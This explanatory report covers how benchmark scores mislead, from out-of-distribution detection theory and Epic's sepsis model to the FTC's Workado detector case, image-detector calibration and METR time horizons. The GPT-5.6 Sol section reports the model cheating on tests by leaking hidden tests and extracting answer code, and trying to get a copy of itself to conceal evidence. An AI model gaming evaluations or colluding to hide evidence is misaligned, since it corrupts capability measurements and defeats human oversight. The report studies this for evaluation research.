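Two other studies from 2026 found that the link between accuracy and detecting outside images can fail when training labels are wrong or incoming images change. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares training methods designed to cope with mislabelled data. In a test with heavy label noise, several methods reached similar accuracy but differed widely in how well they detected outside images. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) studied classifiers that keep adjusting to the images they receive, for example when a camera's pictures become blurred. Recent methods of this kind are more accurate on known classes than earlier ones, but they struggled to reject unknown classes at the same time. They also did not filter out every outside image before learning from the images they received.

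### A theoretical limit on detecting outside inputs

Better methods can't remove the problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of outside input from known inputs alone.

Their definition of learning starts with a collection of possible situations. Each situation *D* consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of outside inputs and the proportions in which the two mix. The algorithm **A** receives a sample *S* of *n* labelled known inputs and no outside inputs, and it chooses a function from a set *H*, such as all the settings of a neural network. Detection is learnable if, for every situation in the collection,

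E[*R*<sub>*D*</sub>(**A**(*S*)) − min<sub>*h* in *H*</sub> *R*<sub>*D*</sub>(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*), where ε(*n*) shrinks to 0 as *n* grows

*R*<sub>*D*</sub> is the average loss, which counts both misclassified known inputs and mistakes about which inputs are outside. (Strictly, "min" is an infimum, the lowest value that functions in *H* can approach.) With enough data, the algorithm must do nearly as well as the best function in *H*, and the same rate ε(*n*) must hold for all the situations.

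Fang and colleagues first allowed every possible situation, including those where known and outside inputs can look the same. Detection is then impossible to learn for any *H* that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into known and outside. For example, a digit reader may sometimes receive letters, and a handwritten zero and a capital O can be the same shape. If 10% of these shapes are letters, the best policy is to accept them all, but if 90% are letters, the best policy is to reject them all. Each policy is wrong 10% of the time in the case it suits and 90% of the time in the other. The training data contain only digits and are identical in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the policies, and more digits won't help.

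The second result is more surprising, because it covers situations where known and outside inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, *H* contains a function that rejects it.
- *H* has a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different ways its functions can divide up a set of inputs.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a function in *H* can accept as known.

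In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension, which standard neural networks have, is normally enough to guarantee learning. It isn't enough for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because the algorithm has no examples of them to learn from. Fang and colleagues proved similar results with AUROC in place of average loss.

The theorems rule out a single algorithm that succeeds in every situation, but a particular detector may still do very well on the outside inputs it receives. If developers work with a limited number of known datasets, detection is learnable exactly when some function in *H* can be nearly optimal both at classifying the known inputs and at rejecting all the permitted kinds of outside input. Fang and colleagues expect this condition to be realistic when outside images clearly differ from known ones in content and style. The theorems also assume that training includes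 no outside inputs, whereas the best Tor classifiers learned from thousands of them.

Requiring a single rate for all situations is also strict. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed this requirement by using a weaker notion called non-uniform learnability, and several of the impossible cases became possible. They consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. A developer can therefore show that a system rejects particular kinds of outside input, but a claim that it rejects anything unfamiliar depends on assumptions about the inputs it will receive.

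### The Epic sepsis model

A model's score can change a lot when only the data and the definition of a right answer change, as happened with a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released the model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

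In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 stays at their hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, so a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients at the hospital's threshold. It found a third of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

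In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

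Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital and had used a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the AUROC covers all thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain the fall to 0.63. The objection about tuning is stronger. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic also objected to the different definition and the omission of two earlier studies.

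Later research showed that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The patients' condition could also change suddenly. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

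Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Later testing confirmed this figure, unlike the one for the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. The table shows the results with each site's threshold set to give a recall of 60%.

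| Health system | Base rate | AUROC | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14%. The new version was better everywhere, but most of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest precision, because so few of its patients had sepsis. The score threshold that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

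Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded from these figures any patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the recall there from 60% to 42%, although no model could have given much warning of sepsis that began so soon.

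The choice of patients and the definition of sepsis still affect the score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the results. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, it was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis, which made the overall task easier.

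Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues.

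## Detectors of AI-written text and AI-made images

A hospital can check a sepsis model against its own patient records, as Michigan did with Epic's. But people who use AI-text detectors seldom know whether AI wrote the texts they submit, so they depend on the accuracy figure the seller advertises. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a deceptive advertising case over one such figure.

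### Where Workado's 98% came from

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sells tools for producing marketing copy. From November 2022 it offered an "AI Content Detector" on its website, which coloured the sentences in a submitted text red, orange or green according to how machine-like they read. Unlimited use later cost $49 a month. The company claimed on the website that the detector was 98.3% accurate and could detect text from programs including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

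According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or trained the model, or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-generated academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, in which the students Sivesind and Winje describe their detectors, lists an accuracy of 98.2% for this model and 98.4% for a larger one. The students labeled both figures "in-domain", which means that the test abstracts came from the same collection as the training abstracts. That collection consisted of research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, but Workado's advertisements extended the result to other kinds of text and to other AI programs.

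### What the 53% measures

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written texts was 74.5%. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts, a figure that measures recall because it excludes the model's results on human writing.

Several summaries of the case blurred the two. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC described 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supported the case, left out the type of content entirely and wrote that the service "was only 53% accurate" (EPIC, 2025). The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) came closer, tying the figure to non-academic AI-generated text. Metrey (2025), in a law firm's summary, *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*,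 gave both numbers but described the 74.5% as accuracy on "mixed content". In the complaint, that figure is for a mix of human and AI writing, but "mixed content" could also be read as a mix of academic and other text, which the students also tested.

The difference matters to anyone accused because of a red sentence. If the non-academic test had equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, and the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from the same run, the model must have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. The same calculation works for the research abstracts.

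| Test texts | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | 3.3% |
| Non-academic texts | 74.5% | 53.2% | 4.2% |

Under these assumptions, the model was hardly more likely to flag human writing as AI-written outside its field than within it. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from AI-written text that it misclassified as human.

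Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether AI-written copy would be caught, and the complaint applies it to that use. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If one in ten submitted texts were AI-written, only 10% of the texts flagged by a coin toss would be AI-written, compared with 58% at the rates in the second row of the table. At those rates, a teacher who checked 200 honest essays would still see about eight wrongly flagged.

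Even these figures may not apply to the text Workado's customers check. The non-academic results probably come from the students' other dataset, which consisted of Wikipedia introductions, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an older model. That dataset doesn't cover advertising copy written by Claude, either.

### What the order requires

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, which the company neither admits nor denies in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025. The settlement involved no payment, but each violation of the order could cost up to $53,088.

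The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy or forbid Workado to sell a weak detector. It forbids claims about how well any of the company's AI detectors works unless the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must also keep records of that evidence, and the list of what to keep reads much like a tester's checklist:

- the sources of the test data and the share of each class in it
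- how the preparation of the test data differed from that of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test
- the reasons why the test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases"

The last item would have exposed the problem with the 98.3% figure, because there is no good reason to test a marketing tool only on research abstracts.

Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but the order lets it keep its test records private unless the FTC asks for them. The FTC's May 2025 analysis had described a further duty to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to such a provision. EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another campaign group, asked for independent testing, and the Center also wanted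 the detector's performance published on the website. The FTC declined both requests, saying the duty to hold evidence was enough.

### Testing text detectors on realistic material

Suitable evidence for a general text detector would be harder to collect than a second batch of abstracts, because it would have to cover many kinds of writing and the AI programs people currently use, which keep changing. David (2026) assembled a test collection along these lines, pairing widely used collections of human writing with matching samples from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

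Training a detector on more varied text can still leave weak spots that a pooled score hides. Sivesind and Winje also trained detectors on both Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts. The best of these had an F1 score of 99.3% on a test that mixed the two kinds of text and 99.7% on Wikipedia text alone. On research abstracts alone it scored 82.9%, even though its training data included 10,000 of them. The specialised detector that Workado used scored 98.2% on the abstracts. A buyer who saw only the 99.3% could not tell that the detector did much worse on abstracts.

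People also change AI-written text before anyone checks it. Workado encouraged this by offering a paraphrasing tool on its website for text that its detector had flagged, and in an April 2024 advertisement it promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". If the tool worked as advertised, it produced texts that Workado's detector would miss, and no test on unedited ChatGPT abstracts could measure how often that happened. It may also be unclear whether an edited text should count as AI-written. A person may have drafted it, had an AI reword it, and corrected the result, so testers have to decide how much AI involvement counts before they can score a detector.

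Human writing varies as well. Workado boasted on its website that its detector was so good it would flag human-written text that sounded robotic. This could be useful to a customer who wants livelier prose, but it is a false positive for a student with a stiff style.

### Image detectors and unfamiliar generators

Detectors of AI-made images have the same two classes and a similar weakness. Their reference set consists of real photographs and the generators whose images they were trained on, but companies keep releasing new generators.

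*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors trained on real photographs and on fakes made by ProGAN, a 2018 generator. The test used fakes from 16 generators, including ProGAN, with an equal number of real images for each. CNNSpot, a 2020 detector, correctly classified 100% of the images in the ProGAN test and 51% in the test with DALL·E 2, a 2022 OpenAI generator. A program that called every image real would have scored 50%.

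The detectors mostly erred by labeling unfamiliar fakes as real photographs, much as the students' model labeled unfamiliar AI text as human writing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector learns to recognize particular traces that a generator leaves, such as noise at certain frequencies or odd edges. When an image lacks those traces, the detector labels it real. It has no separate label for fakes of an unknown kind, so "real" covers both those and photographs.

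Everyday changes to an image can have a similar effect. AIDE, a detector from 2025, had the best average of the nine detectors, 92.8% over the 16 generators. After light JPEG compression, like that from saving or sharing a picture, its average fell to 65.9%.

### Moving the threshold

A detector's accuracy may fall on images from a new generator even though its scores still separate them from real photographs. Suppose a detector gives real photographs scores around −6 and familiar fakes scores around +6, and calls an image fake if its score is above 0. Fakes from a new generator score around −2. The detector misses nearly all of them, but a threshold of −4 would separate them from the photographs almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues argue that much of the reported drop in accuracy comes from a misplaced threshold, and that developers can reverse it by moving the threshold, without retraining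 the detector.

Their argument starts from what the score means. An ideally trained detector's score for an image *x* is the logarithm of the odds that the image is fake, given the training data:

*f*(*x*) = log { [*P*<sub>train</sub>(*x* | fake) × *P*<sub>train</sub>(fake)] / [*P*<sub>train</sub>(*x* | real) × *P*<sub>train</sub>(real)] }

Here *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x* | fake) is how likely a fake in the training data is to look like *x*, and *P*<sub>train</sub>(fake) is the share of fakes. A score of 0 means even odds. With a new generator, the likelihood of each fake changes, and so may the share of fakes. If real photographs stay the same, the correct log-odds are *f*(*x*) + Δ(*x*), where

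Δ(*x*) = log [*P*<sub>new</sub>(*x* | fake) / *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x* | fake)] + log [new odds of a fake / training odds of a fake]

The second term is the same for every image. Yang and colleagues assume the first is roughly the same too, because images from one generator tend to differ from the training fakes in a consistent way. Δ is then a constant, and the best rule is to call an image fake if its score is above −Δ. In the example, Δ is 4.

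To find the new threshold, they took 100 random images from the test data. In the version with labels, they knew which images were real, so they estimated the distribution of scores for each class and chose the threshold that minimized the sum of the two error rates. In the version without labels, they looked for the point around which the scores balanced. The next table gives the accuracy of Effort, the 2025 detector that gained the most in this test.

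| Generator of the fakes | Original threshold | Moved with labels | Moved without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72% | 89% | 80% |
| VQDM | 75% | 90% | 79% |
| Midjourney | 51% | 69% | 69% |
| DALL·E 2 | 53% | 63% | 62% |
| Average of all 16 | 79% | 89% | 85% |

A second set of tests supported the argument even more strongly. RINE, a 2024 detector trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, correctly classified only 53% of images in the test with a generator called GLIDE. With a new threshold, it correctly classified 97%. Evidently, the detector's scores already separated GLIDE's images from real ones, and the low accuracy came from the original threshold.

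### What recalibration needs

Yang and colleagues report good results with as few as ten images, but those images have to come from the data on which the detector will be used, and they must include fakes from the new generator. This requirement is reasonable for a website that has already noticed a wave of fakes from a particular program, but a newspaper with a single suspicious photograph has nothing to recalibrate on. A developer who collects samples from the new generator has in effect added it to the reference set, so the improved score no longer measures performance on an unknown generator.

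The constant shift is also a strong assumption. If the first term of Δ were the same for every new fake, the new generator could only produce images that the old one might have produced, in the same relative proportions. But a new generator is worrying because it makes images that the old one couldn't. The equation is best read as a reason to try a new threshold, and the case for doing so depends on the experiments, where the gains vary a lot between generators. Even with labels, Effort was still wrong about more than a third of the images in the DALL·E 2 test. Some detectors got worse without labels, including CNNSpot, which fell from 50% to 38% in one test.

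The base rate also matters, because the tests contained as many fakes as photographs and both versions of the method make use of that. Without labels, the simplest balance point is the average score. In the example above, an even mix of photographs at −6 and new fakes at −2 gives an average of −4, which is the right threshold. If only 5% of the images were fake, the average would be −5.8, in the middle of the photographs' scores, and the detector would call nearly half of the photographs fake. The full method gives less weight to uncertain scores and may avoid such a bad result, but it still has to find two groups in data where one is tiny.

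With labels, the procedure gives equal weight to the error rates on photographs and fakes, which again suits an even mix. Suppose that Effort correctly accepts 99% of photographs at its original threshold. To average 79.35% on an even mix, it must catch about 60% of fakes. Suppose also that after recalibration it is right about 89.5% of each class. On a website where one image in a hundred is fake, precision would be 38% at the original threshold and 8% at the new one, and overall accuracy would fall from 98.6% to 89.5%. This split of errors is invented, but it shows that a threshold that is badly placed for an evenly mixed test can still suit a website where fakes are rare. The equation includes a term for the share of fakes, so a developer who knows that share could correct for it.

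### Detectors that no threshold can rescue

The AUROC covers all thresholds, so a badly placed one can't explain a drop in it.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare its detector, FOX, with others on 14 generators not used in FOX's training, including the recent GPT-Image (OpenAI) and Nano Banana Pro (Google). "Retrained" means that the researchers trained an existing detector again on FOX's training images.

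| Detector | Stable Diffusion 2 | Midjourney 7 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | GPT-Image-2 | Mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.836 | 0.637 | 0.335 | 0.427 | 0.294 | 0.638 |
| B-Free | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 0.668 | 0.731 | 0.933 |
| B-Free, retrained | 0.908 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.914 |
| DINO-MAC, retrained | 0.991 | 0.789 | 0.942 | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.937 |
| FOX | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.949 | 0.907 | 0.974 |

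B-Free separates Stable Diffusion 2 images from real ones perfectly, but its AUROC on GPT-Image-1.5 is only 0.668. If its ROC curve has the usual shape, bulging towards the top left, no threshold can exceed 66.8% accuracy on an even mix of GPT-Image-1.5 fakes and photographs. RINE does worse, with an AUROC below 0.5 on three of these generators. It tends to give real photographs higher fake scores than the fakes, which a new threshold can't correct. RINE is the detector that recovered so well on GLIDE, although the two studies probably used versions with different training data.

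The real photographs used with the four newest generators also came from a different collection, chosen to differ from the usual ones, so unfamiliar photographs may explain part of B-Free's fall. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because B-Free scored above 0.92 on two of those four generators, Midjourney 7 and Nano Banana Pro.

Retraining B-Free raised its AUROC on GPT-Image-1.5 from 0.668 to 0.832 but lowered it on Stable Diffusion 2 from 1.000 to 0.908, and the mean fell slightly. The mean is a poor guide here in any case. The original B-Free's mean of 0.933 would look reassuring to a buyer who didn't know that most of the suspicious images were coming from GPT-Image-1.5.

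FOX's results are the best evidence that detectors can work on generators that were not in their training data. It has the highest AUROC on all the newest generators in the table, without training on any samples from them. FOX is built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model pretrained on a huge collection of images, which the researchers adjusted only briefly for detection. A detector trained less on particular fakes may rely less on one generator's quirks.

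A detector with an AUROC of 0.907 on GPT-Image-2 would catch only about a third of the fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of photographs, assuming the scores of photographs and fakes follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption and at the same false-positive rate, B-Free would catch about 7%.

Choosing the best version of FOX required testing outside the training collection. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared four versions built on the same vision model. On held-out images from the training collection, all four had an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999, but on images from five generators in another benchmark, they ranged from 0.950 to 0.997. The version selected for its score on the training collection did worst, at 0.950, while a version whose vision model the researchers had not adjusted reached 0.988. The best version, at 0.997, was selected using a separately collected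 set of images. Those images needed labels, but they didn't have to come from the generators in the final test.

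## Task-length scores from a fixed pool of tasks

The best-known score based on a fixed task pool is the *time horizon*, which the non-profit METR calculates for leading AI models. If a model has a time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

Most knowledge work is unlike the tasks in METR's pool. Yet people who share the famous chart of these scores often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

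### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR publishes the scores and describes the current procedure on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The pool is mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, with precise instructions and an answer that a program can check.

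METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, they fit an S-shaped *logistic curve* that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

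P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*b* × (log<sub>2</sub> *H* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)])

Here *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the time horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly the predicted chance of success falls each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is 0 and that chance is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than 16 hours, so the exponent is −0.6 × 4 = −2.4, and the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, which makes the exponent +1.2 and the prediction 23%.

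| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The table doesn't show that the first row is based on many tasks and the last on hardly any. METR's pool contains very few tasks near 64 hours long, so the 23% comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is 3.2 hours in this example. The gap between the 50% and 80% lengths can be wider for real models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. If both figures come from one curve, its slope is about 0.46, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would fail about a sixth of the one-hour tasks.

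### What the score depends on

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work on its own. AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a model doesn't have an even chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

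The human times come from people who were new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the code might need much less time. Real work is also messier than the test tasks, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their scores also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Kapoor and colleagues cite a similar finding that software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

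Nine months after the 2025 paper, one of its main authors warned in an article for METR that readers were overestimating the precision of the scores and drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus on a screen. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on visual ones. The ratio dates from 2025 and may have shrunk since.

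A 50% chance of success is also too low for many purposes. The author noted that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Measuring the length at which a model is 99% reliable would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still complete all 300 about one time in twenty. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

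For the invented model, the fitted curve puts the 99% horizon at about five minutes. But a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the results on short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only on long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and its estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

The author still stands by the trend, which the paper put at one doubling every six to seven months. This defends the measure well, because many errors in the scores cancel out in the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The defence is weaker for recent models because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. A consistent error in estimating those times could make progress since 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

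### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in the version of the pool that METR used through the summer of 2026 take a human 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

Even if a model solved all five tasks of a given length, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as 55%, by the usual standard of 95% confidence. Repeating the tasks would add little information, because models often succeed or fail at the same task every time.

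The estimates had become imprecise well before the warning. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but it persuaded her that her prediction was much too low.

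While models still failed many of its tasks, a fixed pool also gave an upper limit on what they could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that developers and researchers could still set such limits for a time by building harder tests, but that METR's pool was running out of hard enough tasks by early 2026. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, its score shows only that it is at least capable enough to pass them. Two such models may differ greatly on longer tasks, and the pool can't measure that difference.

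METR could add longer tasks to its benchmark. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, which criticizes the benchmark, asks why METR hasn't done so, given that it has the money. A reply on METR's behalf says that work is under way but that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than cost. METR had built one set, called MirrorCode, with the research group Epoch AI. Its tasks were less representative of the existing pool, and models seem to have solved part of the set while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it.

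### GPT-5.6 Sol

A shortage of long tasks makes the score very sensitive to how testers treat a few runs. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method to improve its score. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

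METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

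Each way of scoring a cheating run can bias the result. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for a customer who wants the task done properly, but it may understate capability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out makes the remaining runs too easy if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Excluding cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

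Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. According to Metavert, METR's May 2026 report found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Cheating rates differ between models, and METR believes they also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions. A time horizon therefore partly measures how well a particular model and test resist cheating.

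### A conclusion about risk from other evidence

Although it had no reliable measurement, METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both are claims that a model lacks an ability, like Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, so underestimating Sol's capability would be the dangerous error.

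METR relied on two other kinds of evidence: Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an exact horizon for Sol, only on the premise that a model close to the existing ones can't do something as demanding as running AI research by itself.

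That is a sensible argument for a modest step from one model to the next, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has made an unusual jump. The other benchmarks are also collections of tasks that somebody chose, and OpenAI supplied the scores. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

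METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

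### Evidence from inside a developer

METR had much better access for its next major assessment. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

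METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public figures, which come from an internal index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

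The index adds many more tasks, but most still have clear answers, so METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the finding without the qualifier, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as in the previous year.

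The internal data mattered because a list of public models can be as incomplete as a list of tasks. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The results for unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. METR's published horizons omit even some public models because it lacks the staff to measure them all, and METR tells readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

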